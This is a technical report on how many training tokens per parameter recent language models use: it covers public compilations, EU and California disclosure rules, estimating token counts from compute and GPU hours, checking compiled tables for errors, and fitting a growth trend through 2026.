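Thompson's chart covers the least for this report's purposes because it leaves out mixture-of-experts models and shows only highlights, but it is useful for finding extremes. Thompson lists Qwen3-0.6B as the 2025 record holder, with 36 trillion tokens for 600 million parameters, or 60,000 tokens per parameter. In April 2026, Liquid AI passed it with LFM2.5-350M, which used 28 trillion tokens, or 80,000 per parameter. Such records are poor evidence of typical practice, and a chart of highlights is likely to overrepresent them.

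The compilations also treat undisclosed token counts differently. Of the eight models in both Epoch AI's table and Tramel's tracker, two, xAI's Grok-1 and Mistral Large 2, have a token count in Epoch AI's table but are listed as "undisclosed" in Tramel's tracker. Epoch AI flags its count for Grok-1 as speculative but attaches no note to the one for Mistral Large 2. Epoch AI also dates Grok-1 to November 2023, when xAI announced the model, while Tramel dates it to March 2024, when xAI released the weights. The four-month gap matters little for a single model, but a merged table should use one dating convention.

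None of the three is enough on its own for a record that runs to late 2026. DeepSeek-V4, MAI-Thinking-1 and Inkling, for instance, are too recent for Epoch AI's table or Tramel's tracker. Inkling is an open-weight model that the American company Thinking Machines released in July 2026. Willison reports that it has 41 billion active and 975 billion total parameters and was trained on 45 trillion tokens, or 1,098 per active parameter and 46 per total parameter. Those tokens include images, audio and video as well as text, so 45 trillion is an upper limit on the number of text tokens.

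### What the leading closed developers disclose

*Claude Debuts Another Opus*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 as undisclosed. *GPT 6*, Thompson's page on OpenAI's model, has lines for both the parameter count and the number of tokens, but reserves the figures for "Institutional clients", so a public record can't use them.

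The EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model on the European market, open-weight or closed, to publish a summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. Providers report the size of their text data by ticking one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion.

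The Commission calls these "three very broad ranges" and justifies them as a balance between transparency and trade secrets. A provider may volunteer more detail, and the form from the European Commission (2025) allows an approximate size in another unit instead.

The middle range spans a factor of 10,000. *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, Maynard's dataset of the published summaries, shows that Microsoft ticked this range for its Phi-4 models. For the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, it corresponds to between 0.07 and 714 tokens per parameter. Microsoft had already published a count of about 10 trillion tokens, so the range added no information in this case.

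All the leading closed developers report the top range, "More than 10 trillion tokens". OpenAI gives this answer in its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), as does Anthropic in its *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. Maynard records the same answer for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark. These answers give no ratio without a parameter count, but a compute estimate would allow a weak inference about model size. If a developer used 10²⁶ FLOP and trained on at least 10 trillion tokens, 6ND implies at most about 1.7 trillion active parameters.

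The top range is more informative for a small model of known size. Mistral's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) for Ministral 3 8B also reports more than 10 trillion text tokens, which suggests a ratio above 1,250. This is not a strict lower bound on tokens seen per parameter, because providers report the size of the data, and a developer may assemble more text than it trains on, as Skywork's did. The reported size must also cover every stage from pretraining to post-training, but it may exclude datasets that keep changing. Mistral names an earlier model, Mistral Small 3.1, as the basis for Ministral. In such cases the European Commission's *General FAQ* lets the provider report only the data for the further training, so the total may omit the earlier model's tokens.

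The obligation dates from August 2025, but in March 2026 the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) reported summaries from only four providers, all makers of small or open-source models. The Commission has been able to enforce the rule since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Five days after that date, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) counted 39 summaries. The lab's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80, including those for Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4. It also lists 46 models for which the lab thinks a summary is due but could find none, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6. Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027.

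The list is worth checking before searching by hand, because there is no central register. The lab found OpenAI's summaries on a general help page about the AI Act rather than in each model's documentation.

California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, is no more precise. Developers of generative AI must post a description of their training datasets on their websites, including the number of data points, "which may be in general ranges". The law does not define a data point, so a developer could count documents or images instead of tokens. A document count must be multiplied by an average length in tokens before it can be used in the ratio. Exact token counts for closed models will therefore still depend on what developers choose to publish.

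### Estimating a token count from compute

When a developer has published the model's size but not its token count, a compute estimate can supply the missing number. Rearranging C ≈ 6ND gives

D ≈ C / 6N

Mistral Large 2, a dense open-weight model from July 2024, is the simple case. It has 123 billion parameters, and Epoch AI estimates its training compute at about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. At six operations per parameter per token, training takes 7.38 × 10¹¹ operations per token. Dividing the compute by this gives 28.5 trillion tokens. The unrounded compute figure gives about 29 trillion, the value in Epoch AI's table, or 235 tokens per parameter.

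Because the model's size is fixed here, the token estimate is proportional to the compute estimate rather than to its square root, so any percentage error in compute carries over in full. If Mistral used half as much compute as estimated, it trained on about 14 trillion tokens, and the ratio falls to 117 tokens per parameter.

Epoch AI's figure of 6.2 trillion tokens for Grok-1 fits the same formula, with 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and 79 billion active parameters. But Epoch AI did not fill in every row this way. Its table lists 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP and 13 billion active parameters for Mixtral 8x7B, which would imply about 9.9 trillion tokens, yet the token count is blank. A compiler should either impute the token count wherever the inputs exist or leave all such cells empty. Otherwise the set of models in the trend depends on which gaps someone happened to fill.

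Dividing a published compute estimate by 6N gives new information about the token count only if the estimate was based on something other than a token count, such as hardware and training time. Many published estimates were calculated as 6ND from a disclosed token count, so dividing them by 6N returns that same count.

### Estimating a token count from hardware

Mistral Large 4 needs this longer route. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, reported the release of the weights in October 2026. The model has 1 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active, but Mistral appears not to have published a token count. The further details it promised at launch were about the architecture, benchmarks and post-training. Mistral states on its help pages that it does not disclose its training datasets, and Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency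 Report* found no information on how the company acquires its data. An EU summary would probably add only that the training text exceeded 10 trillion tokens.

What Mistral and the press do provide is 3,800 Grace Blackwell GPUs and a training time of roughly two months. Training compute is then

C ≈ GPUs × seconds × peak speed × utilisation × share of time spent on pretraining

and dividing by 6N gives the tokens. The last three factors are assumptions.

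**Peak speed.** Nvidia rates a Blackwell GPU in a Grace Blackwell system at about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. (Its marketing often quotes twice that, which applies only when half the numbers in a calculation are zero.)

**Utilisation** is the fraction of the peak speed that goes into the arithmetic counted by 6ND. The rest goes to waiting for data from memory or other chips, restarts after failures, and operations that 6ND leaves out. DeepSeek-V3's developer published the figures needed to calculate it. The model's 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP over 2.664 million GPU hours comes to 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second per chip, about 35% of the 16-bit peak of the Nvidia H800. Newer and faster chips are harder to use fully, so 30% is a reasonable central value for Mistral, with 20% and 40% as limits.

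**Share of time on pretraining.** Mistral was still running reinforcement learning when it launched the preview on 6 October, and continued for three more weeks before releasing the weights. The calculation excludes those three weeks because they came after the two months, but some of the two months probably went to earlier reinforcement learning. The central estimate for pretraining's share of the two months is 80%, with limits of 60% and 95%.

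"Roughly two months" is itself vague, so the table lets it vary from 50 to 70 days.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUs | 3,800 | 3,800 | 3,800 |
| Training time | 50 days | 60 days | 70 days |
| Peak speed per GPU (operations per second) | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| Utilisation | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Share of time on pretraining | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| Pretraining compute (FLOP) | 4.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁵ |
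| Training tokens | 17 trillion | 40 trillion | 74 trillion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 340 | 820 | 1,520 |
| Tokens per total parameter | 17 | 40 | 74 |

In the central case, 3,800 GPUs running for 60 days provide 1.97 × 10¹⁰ GPU-seconds. At 30% of peak for 80% of the time, they perform 1.18 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Each token requires 6 × 49 billion = 2.94 × 10¹¹ FLOP, so the compute is enough for about 40 trillion tokens. Using the press figure of 4,000 GPUs would raise this to 42 trillion, a small change compared with the other uncertainties.

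The outer columns assume that every guess is wrong in the same direction, which is unlikely. If the errors in time, utilisation and pretraining share are independent, they can be combined as proportional errors by taking the square root of the sum of their squared logarithms. This narrows the range to about 24 to 58 trillion tokens, or 480 to 1,190 per active parameter, with the top still about 2.4 times the bottom.

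The true token count could fall outside even the wide range for two reasons. First, each Grace Blackwell unit combines one ordinary processor with two GPUs, so if Mistral's figure of 3,800 refers to units, all the token estimates double. Second, if Mistral did most of its arithmetic in 8-bit or 4-bit numbers, which Blackwell chips process much faster, it could have exceeded 40% of the 16-bit peak. DeepSeek used 8-bit arithmetic for much of V3's training, so the 35% reference figure already includes some of this gain, but perhaps not as much as Blackwell allows.

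DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which also has 49 billion active parameters, provides a rough check. DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. Mistral could have reached that count at a utilisation of about 25%, with the other central assumptions unchanged, so 40 trillion is believable. Moving Mistral's estimate to 33 trillion to match would still be a mistake, because the entry would then repeat DeepSeek's choice as if it were Mistral's, and a trend fitted to the record would look more regular than the evidence justifies.

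The number of GPUs alone is not enough for these estimates. Franzen reports that Mistral Large 3, the previous model, has 41 billion active parameters and was trained on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, but without the training time, its compute can't be estimated. GPT-6 Astra is harder still. Even if a forecaster estimated C from OpenAI's 100,000 GPUs and a guessed training time, splitting C into parameters and tokens would require assuming a ratio between them, and the model's tokens per parameter would just be that assumed ratio. For such a model, the token and parameter fields should stay blank, even if the compute field is filled in.

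For Mistral Large 4, a compiler can enter 40 trillion tokens as an imputed value, with the range of 24 to 58 trillion and the assumptions beside it. The count includes image tokens because the model is multimodal, so the field for unique text stays empty. If Mistral later publishes a token count, or only the GPU hours it spent on pretraining, the compiler can replace the weakest assumptions without redoing the rest.

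## Checking how reliable the compiled figures are

The public tables reproduce developers' token counts accurately, at least for the well-known models that appear in more than one table. The greater risks are counts estimated by outsiders, upper limits entered as exact figures, and the choice of which models to include. These need checking before anyone fits a trend, because a few rows at the start and end of the period strongly affect the result.

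### Tracing shared rows back to the developers

Eight models appear in both Epoch AI's table of ratios and Tramel's tracker. The table below compares the training-token counts in these two sources, in trillions, with those the developers published.

| Model | Developer | Epoch AI | Tramel |
|---|---|---|---|
| DBRX | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1-405B | 15.6 | 15.6 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | "up to 18" | 18 | 18 |
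| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.8 | 14.8 | 14.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 15.5 | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Jamba 1.5-Large | None found | Blank | Undisclosed |
| Grok-1 | None | 6.2 | Undisclosed |
| Mistral Large 2 | None | 29 | Undisclosed |

Both compilers match the developer in all five cases where the developer gave a number, or in four of the five if Alibaba's "up to 18 trillion" doesn't count as an exact figure. With so few cases, even a perfect score is compatible with an error rate of up to 45% at the 95% confidence level. The compilers also copied from the same statements, so their agreement shows that they copied carefully but doesn't show whether the developers counted correctly.

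The ratios differ slightly more than the counts because the model sizes are rounded. For example, Epoch AI gives 248 tokens per parameter for Qwen2.5-72B, and Tramel gives 250.

The two real disagreements concern counts that the developers never published. xAI's release text for Grok-1, quoted in *xAI releases Grok base model*, describes the training data only as "a large amount of text data". According to the Vector Institute's *xAI just released a 314B MoE model called Grok-1. So what?*, xAI had said that training took two months but had given no details of the data or hardware.

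Unlike the count for Grok-1, the 29 trillion tokens listed for Mistral Large 2 are not marked as speculative, but Epoch AI left the dataset size blank in that row and filled in only the number of tokens seen. Dividing the model's estimated compute, 2.13 × 10²⁵ FLOP, by six times the square of its 123 billion parameters gives 234.65 tokens per parameter, which matches the table to two decimal places. The row for InCoder, a code model from Meta, also lacks a dataset size, and the same calculation reproduces its ratio of 11.14. Looking for rows with a token count but no dataset size is therefore a quick way to find unlabeled imputed values.

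Epoch AI also marks six rows "checked", including those for Grok-1 and Mistral Large 2. The mark can't mean that the developer confirmed the token count.

### How much each fault changes the trend

To rank the faults, we need a trend to test them on. Epoch AI's table has 33 models with a ratio of tokens to active parameters. Fitting a straight line to the logarithms of those ratios against release date gives growth of 3.05 times a year, close to the 3.1 in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

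If one row's ratio is wrong by a factor f, the slope of the line changes by

(t − t̄) × log₁₀ f / 25.4

Here t is the model's release date in years, t̄ is the average release date (early December 2023), and 25.4 is the sum of the squared distances from that average. An error in a row near the average date barely changes the growth rate, but the same error in a row from 2022 or 2025 can change it substantially.

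| Change to Epoch AI's table | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| None | 3.05 |
| Assume two epochs for Qwen-72B | 3.05 |
| Correct the small errors for LLaMA-65B and BLOOM | 3.06 |
| Convert NLLB's count from words to tokens | 3.00 |
| Correct InCoder's date | 2.99 |
| Halve the counts for both Qwen2.5 models | 2.93 |
| Leave out InCoder, Grok-1 and Mistral Large 2 | 2.93 |
| Leave out BLOOM | 2.69 |
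| Leave out NLLB | 3.42 |
| Multiply the latest model's count by ten | 3.53 |
| Divide by total instead of active parameters | 2.33 |

The choice of divisor affects the growth rate most, followed by a tenfold error in the latest row and then the choice of which early models to include. Leaving out NLLB, a translation model, changes the rate about seven times as much as correcting its units. Most ordinary row errors change the rate by 0.1 or less.

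Some of the compiled token counts are limits recorded as exact figures. Alibaba describes the dataset for Qwen2-72B as "over 7 trillion tokens", and Epoch AI enters 7 trillion, which is probably a little low. Upper limits are a more serious problem. Qwen2.5-32B has the highest ratio in the table, 554, but its count comes from the "up to 18 trillion" that Alibaba gave for the whole family, so the 32B model may have been trained on fewer tokens. Assuming half as many is pessimistic, but Google did train its 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on only about 60% as many tokens as the 27-billion-parameter version.

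Some dataset sizes are recorded in words, and reading them as tokens makes the ratio too low. NLLB's count of 360 billion is in words. At Epoch AI's usual rate of three words to four tokens, that is 480 billion tokens, which raises the ratio from 97 to 130. Units can also vary within one column. *Compute-intensive models*, an Epoch AI table with longer notes, lists 15.6 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1-405B but 6.75 trillion words for Nemotron-4 340B. Nemotron-4's correct ratio is 26.5, but dividing the listed figure by parameters gives 19.9, which would make the model appear to follow the Chinchilla rule.

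Assuming a single epoch can make the ratio too low. If the 3 trillion tokens for Qwen-72B are the size of the dataset and Alibaba trained on it twice, the ratio is 83 tokens per parameter instead of 42. The growth rate stays the same because the model came out within a week of the average date, but repetition is common enough to check for. The Allen Institute for AI trained OLMo 2 32B for 1.5 epochs, up to 6 trillion tokens, so a compiler who recorded the dataset size would get 125 tokens per parameter instead of 188.

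Four of the 37 rows have no ratio. Calculating Mixtral 8x7B's ratio from its compute estimate would give about 760 tokens per active parameter, the highest in the table. Adding this value would barely affect the growth rate, since Mistral released the model in December 2023, but it would raise the whole trend line. For CodeT5+, a code model, Epoch AI's notes list 51.5 billion tokens and 10.8 epochs, which would give about 35 tokens per parameter if both figures apply to the 16-billion-parameter version.

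Some compiled entries have the wrong date or model size. Epoch AI dates InCoder to April 2023, but the paper it links to is from April 2022. Tramel's tracker lists a "Qwen 3 7B" with 5,143 tokens per parameter, but Alibaba never released a Qwen 3 model of that size. The nearest real model has 8 billion parameters, which gives a ratio of about 4,500.

Slipped digits and wrongly added token counts are rarer, but the errors they cause can be much larger. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) lists 20 trillion training tokens for Gemma 2 2B, ten times Google's figure, which raises the ratio from about 770 tokens per parameter to 7,700. It also lists 21 trillion tokens for Gemma 2 9B, apparently the model's own 8 trillion plus the 13 trillion used to train its larger teacher model. Using that total would give 2,270 tokens per parameter instead of 870.

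### Ratios and multiples of 20

Papers often express tokens per parameter as a multiple of the Chinchilla recommendation, and it is easy to confuse the multiple with the ratio itself. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, write that Meta trained Llama-2-7B at about 290 times the recommended ratio. But 2 trillion tokens divided by 7 billion parameters is 286 tokens per parameter, or about 14 times the recommended 20. The paper makes the same mistake with two Google models.

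| Model | Tokens | "Times the recommended ratio", as printed | Tokens per parameter | Correct multiple of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 2 trillion | 290 | 286 | 14 |
| Gemma-7B | 6 trillion | 857 | 857 | 43 |
| Gemma 2-9B | 8 trillion | 889 | 889 | 44 |

The error is in the appendix's review of earlier work and doesn't affect the paper's own experiments, for which the team measured the ratios directly. But someone compiling figures who took 290 as a multiple and converted it back would enter 5,800 tokens per parameter. Multiplying that by the model's size reveals the error, because the result is 41 trillion training tokens, about twenty times what Meta reported.

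Other papers get the units right. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) puts Llama-2-7B at about 286 tokens per parameter, and *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) correctly puts OLMo-7B, trained on 2.46 trillion tokens, at 17.5 times the Chinchilla ratio. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) also gets the units right but uses the wrong token count for Llama-2-7B. It puts the model at 13 times the recommended ratio, which is correct for the 1.8 trillion tokens it cites, but Meta's figure is 2 trillion.

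The number 20 is especially confusing because it can be either a ratio or a multiple of one. The Chinchilla ratio is about 20 tokens per parameter, and Epoch AI's summary of its trend puts recent open-weight models at 20 times that ratio, or about 400 tokens per active parameter.

### Counts that already contain the answer

A token count calculated from compute can't test a claim about compute. Suppose a forecaster wants to know whether developers with more compute choose higher ratios. For an imputed row, the ratio r is C / 6N², where C is compute and N is active parameters, so

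log r = log C − 2 log N − log 6

Any error in the compute estimate changes the ratio by the same factor, so an overestimate moves the model's point up and to the right by equal amounts on a logarithmic chart. Enough such errors would make the ratio appear to rise with compute even if it didn't.

The token figure for Mistral Large 2 rests on a particularly long chain of assumptions. In its notes, Epoch AI calls its compute estimate for the model a guess, based on the chips Mistral may have used, the model's score on the MMLU exam questions and a likely increase over the first Mistral Large. Its estimate for that earlier model starts from a press report that Mistral spent less than €20 million, then assumes €1.90 per GPU hour and 30% utilisation. The figure of 29 trillion tokens therefore already includes an assumption about how quickly Mistral was scaling up, so using it as evidence of growth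 would be partly circular.

The same problem can affect model size. Zhipu AI said it trained its closed model GLM-4 on ten trillion tokens but did not publish a parameter count. Epoch AI took 200 billion parameters from an unsourced outside estimate and calculated 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Anyone who works backwards from that compute figure will get 200 billion parameters again, and a ratio of 50 tokens per parameter, and may mistake the result for confirmation of the estimate.

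Epoch AI infers compute from benchmark scores for some closed models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. In its estimation guide, it warns against using these figures to study how benchmark scores depend on compute. Token counts derived from them would be just as unsuitable for studying whether longer training improves scores.

Circularity also weakens the check of comparing listed compute with 6ND. Of the 32 rows with all the necessary figures, 30 agree to within 25%, but Epoch AI calculated many of the compute figures as 6ND in the first place. The check is still useful for finding rows that need attention. NLLB's listed compute is 2.25 times 6ND, which fits with a data count in words rather than tokens, and perhaps with a further undercount. The figures for Tencent's Hunyuan-Large differ by a factor of 1.6, and the note in its row covers only the token count.

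GPU hours provide a more independent test. For Llama 2-70B, 1.72 million GPU hours at an assumed 40% utilisation give 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, 8% less than the 8.4 × 10²³ from 6ND. For Llama 3-70B, 6.4 million GPU hours at an assumed 43% give 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, 56% more than 6ND gives. Utilisation of about 28% would remove the gap, so Meta's figure of 15 trillion tokens may well be right. Epoch AI records 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a compromise between the two results. Dividing that by 6N would give almost 19 trillion tokens, so a published count should always take precedence over one derived from compute.

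### Which developers disclose

Even a table without errors would cover only developers that publish their figures. *Compute-intensive models* sorts models by training compute, and the newest of its top 16 dates from February 2025. Only two of the 16, the open-weight models Llama 3.1-405B and Nemotron-4 340B, have both a parameter count and a token count published by their developers.

Their ratios, 39 and 26, are also the two lowest of the 13 that Epoch AI's main table lists for 2024. The largest training runs may have lower ratios than the typical open-weight model, in which case the trend would overstate the ratios of the leading closed models. Two dense models are weak evidence for that, especially now that many developers have moved to mixtures of experts.

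The bias could also go the other way. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs*, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in one year as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. With ten times the compute, a company could train a model of the same size on ten times the data, which would multiply the ratio by ten, or train a model ten times larger on the same data, which would divide the ratio by ten. The open-weight record doesn't show which of these the closed developers have done, or whether they have done something in between.

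The open-weight rows are still worth using. They are nearly the only ones that outsiders can check, and they are the right population for a forecast about open-weight models. Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its capability index, so the developers of open and closed models are unlikely to be using wholly different methods.

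Models of similar ability can have different ratios of tokens to parameters, because a developer with less compute has more reason to look for other ways to improve its models. For a closed model, the trend among open-weight models is best treated as a starting guess, with an uncertainty of at least several-fold in either direction. It should not be recorded as a measurement.

The newest rows need extra caution, even among open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* says that coverage of recent releases lags, and its *Database updates* says that staff often add details such as compute some time after they first enter a model. The latest part of a trend can therefore change even if no developer changes its practice, and rows in that part have the most influence on the slope.

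### A checking procedure and confidence grades

The checks are quickest in this order:

1. Save a dated copy of the table, so that later additions don't silently change the result.
2. Find the developer's own sentence for each count and copy it, including words such as "over", "up to" and "approximately".
3. Confirm that the developer released a model of that exact size, and that the date is the right one.
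4. Convert words to tokens, and check whether the figure is the size of the dataset or the number of tokens seen.
5. Recalculate the ratio, then multiply it by the parameter count to see whether the implied number of tokens is plausible.
6. Compare compute with 6ND and investigate any gap above about 25%. Use GPU hours where the developer published them.
7. Refit the trend without each doubtful row in turn, starting with the earliest and latest.

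Epoch AI's confidence labels can't replace a grade for the token count. According to Epoch AI's documentation, each label describes the least certain of compute, parameters and dataset size, ignoring blank fields. Grok-3 is therefore labelled "Confident" even though it has no parameter or token count. "Confident" means accurate to within a factor of 3, "Likely" a factor of 10 and "Speculative" a factor of about 30, each with 90% probability. Mistral Large 2 is labelled "Likely", so its true ratio of tokens to parameters could be anywhere from 23 to 2,300 if all the uncertainty is in the compute estimate.

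A model's label can also differ between Epoch AI's lists. ByteDance's closed model Doubao-pro is "Speculative" in *Compute-intensive models* but "High-precision" in the list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP. Its ratio would be 17 tokens per parameter, based on unconfirmed figures of 500 billion parameters and 50 terabytes of text, with the text size converted to tokens.

The grades below apply to the token count alone. The error ranges are judgements based on the cases above.

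| Grade | Evidence for the token count | Examples | Plausible error | Use in a trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The developer gives a specific count for this model | DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.1-405B | A few per cent | Include |
| B | The developer gives a limit or a family total, or leaves the number of epochs unclear | Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen2-72B, Qwen-72B | Up to a factor of 2 | Include, then test other values |
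| C | The compiler calculates it from other published figures, such as GPU numbers or sentence counts | Mistral Large 4, NLLB | A factor of 2 or 3 | Only as a test of the main result |
| D | The compiler calculates it from guessed compute or unconfirmed reports | Mistral Large 2, Grok-1, Doubao-pro | A factor of 10 or more | Exclude |
| Blank | Nothing beyond a broad range | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 | – | Exclude |

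InCoder belongs in grade C until someone traces its compute estimate. Removing it along with NLLB, Grok-1 and Mistral Large 2 leaves 29 rows in grades A and B and raises the growth rate from 3.05× to 3.28× per year.

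## Fitting the trend and extending it to 2026

In August 2025, Venkat Somala and Yafah Edelman of Epoch AI estimated that tokens per active parameter in open-weight models had grown 3.1 times a year since 2022. The estimate fits the years it covers fairly well, although its uncertainty is wide. Extended into 2026, it gives ratios about twice those of the largest open-weight models with published token counts.

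### How the fit works

The fit used in the earlier tests of row errors covers the 33 models in Epoch AI's table that have a tokens-per-parameter ratio, all with at least 6.7 billion total parameters.

If a ratio multiplies by the same factor every year, its logarithm rises by the same amount every year, so the points should scatter around a straight line:

log₁₀ r = a + bt

Here r is tokens per active parameter and t is the release date in years. Least squares chooses the a and b that make the squared vertical distances from the points to the line as small as possible. Writing y for log₁₀ r, and a bar for an average, the slope is

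b = Σ(t − t̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(t − t̄)²

For these 33 models, the slope is 12.3 / 25.4 = 0.485, which gives a yearly growth factor of 10^0.485 = 3.05. The fitted line rises from about 12 tokens per active parameter in March 2022 to about 460 in July 2025.

Individual models typically differ from the trend line by a factor of 2.8 in either direction. This scatter gives the slope a standard error of 0.09 and puts the 95% interval for yearly growth at a factor of 2.0 to 4.7. The interval is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats the models as independent. Eleven of the 33 belong to two families, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen, and a developer's choices for one model carry over to the next.

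Comparing only the endpoints gives slower growth. The ratio rose from Chinchilla's 20 to about 450 in July 2025, a 22-fold increase in 3.3 years, or 2.6 times a year. The fitted line is steeper because two very low ratios in 2022 make it start at 12 instead of 20.

### Which models the slope depends on

The table below shows the fit repeated with different sets of models. The six flagships in one row are MiniMax-01, OLMo 2 32B, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 4 Maverick, Qwen3-235B-A22B and GLM-4.5. Each is the largest model of its family from the first seven months of 2025, and all are missing from Epoch AI's table.

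| Models in the fit | Number | Growth per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's table, unchanged | 33 | 3.05 | 2.0 to 4.7 |
| Without BLOOM and GLM-130B | 31 | 2.4 | 1.6 to 3.6 |
| Without any of the five models from 2022 | 28 | 3.2 | 1.9 to 5.4 |
| Dense models only | 27 | 3.4 | 2.0 to 5.6 |
| At least 30 billion total parameters | 26 | 3.5 | 2.3 to 5.3 |
| With six flagships from 2025 added | 39 | 3.4 | 2.4 to 4.9 |
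| With Qwen3-0.6B added | 34 | 3.9 | 2.3 to 6.6 |
| Unchanged, but divided by total parameters | 33 | 2.3 | 1.4 to 3.8 |

BLOOM and GLM-130B, with 2 and 3 tokens per parameter, came out in the summer of 2022, when their developers were still following the pattern of GPT-3. Removing both lowers growth to 2.4 times a year. Removing every model from 2022 instead raises growth slightly, to 3.2, because the other three models of that year, Chinchilla, UL2 and NLLB, had ratios of 20 to 97, which are high for their date and lower the slope. The rise therefore continued well after developers had absorbed the Chinchilla result, and the industry's switch from the 2020 advice to the 2022 advice doesn't fully explain the fast growth.

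Growth among dense models alone was 3.4 times a year, and this part of the rise does not depend on the choice of divisor.

All the intervals overlap heavily. The table supports growth by a factor of between two and five a year up to mid-2025, and its 33 points are too scattered to justify quoting 3.1 without a range.

### Keeping small models apart

Adding one small model, Qwen3-0.6B, which has 60,000 tokens per parameter, raises the fitted growth rate from 3.05x to 3.9x per year. Alibaba trained all the Qwen3 models on about the same number of tokens, so the largest, Qwen3-235B-A22B, has only 1,636 per active parameter. Ratios within this family therefore differ by a factor of 37, as much as the fitted trend rises in more than three years.

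More recent families show the same pattern. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes six models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, which are unrelated to Moonshot's Kimi K2. The university trained four of them on the same 22 trillion tokens. With embeddings counted, the ratio is about 630 tokens per parameter for the 32B dense model, 2,400 for the 7B and 4,300 for the 3.7B. The flagship, with 375 billion parameters, was trained on only 15.1 trillion tokens before mid-training. A chart of these models would show a wide spread of ratios even though most were trained on the same data.

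*LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) allows an even cleaner comparison because it covers a dense model and a mixture of experts trained on the same 10.5 trillion tokens in the same order of phases. The dense model has 8.6 billion parameters, which gives 1,220 tokens per parameter. The mixture of experts has 32 billion parameters, of which 3.8 billion are active, which gives 2,740 tokens per active parameter but 327 per total parameter.

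Comparing models of similar size removes most of this effect. Among dense models labeled 7B or 8B, Llama 2-7B had 286 tokens per parameter in July 2023, NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-8B had 475 that November, and IBM's Granite 3.0 8B had 1,500 in October 2024. Qwen3-8B reached about 4,500 in spring 2025. The two new models in this class, from LLM-jp and the K2-Horizon team in autumn 2026, have 1,220 and 2,400. These ratios give no sign that the tripling has continued, though two models are too few to establish a decline.

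### The record in 2026

The next table lists large open-weight models from 2026. The last column gives the value of the fitted line in the middle of the given month, if growth had continued at 3.05 times a year. A dash means the figure has not yet been established.

| Model | 2026 date | Active parameters | Total parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter | Trend line (active) |
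|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | January | 32 billion | 1.04 trillion | 30.5 trillion, with Kimi K2's | 953 | 29 | 820 |
| GLM-5 | February | 40 billion | 744 billion | 28.5 trillion | 713 | 38 | 900 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | June | 49 billion | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 673 | 21 | 1,300 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | June | 13 billion | 284 billion | 32 trillion | 2,460 | 113 | 1,300 |
| LongCat-2.0 | Mid-year | 48 billion | 1.6 trillion | over 35 trillion | 729 | 22 | 1,300 |
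| Inkling | July | 41 billion | 975 billion | 45 trillion | 1,098 | 46 | 1,400 |
| Kimi K3 | July | 104 billion | 2.8 trillion | – | – | – | 1,400 |
| Qwen3.8 | August | 95 billion | 2.4 trillion | – | – | – | 1,600 |
| A.X K2 | August | 33 billion | 688 billion | 8.2 trillion | 248 | 12 | 1,600 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September | 16 billion | 748 billion | 45 trillion | 2,810 | 60 | 1,700 |
| K2-Horizon-375B | November | 23.6 billion | 379 billion | 15.1 trillion | 640 | 40 | 2,100 |

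Several of these rows needed a decision about what to count. The model card for *LongCat-2.0*, from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, gives about 48 billion active parameters. i-SCOOP's *LongCat 2.0 by Meituan pushes trillion parameter models onto Chinese chips* reports that this is an average and that the model uses between 33 and 56 billion depending on the token. The average is the right figure for training compute, which is summed over all tokens. The card is undated, so the mid-year date is inferred from the rival models in its benchmark table. The total parameter count includes 135 billion in a table of embeddings for short token sequences. Leaving them out raises tokens per total parameter from 22 to 24.

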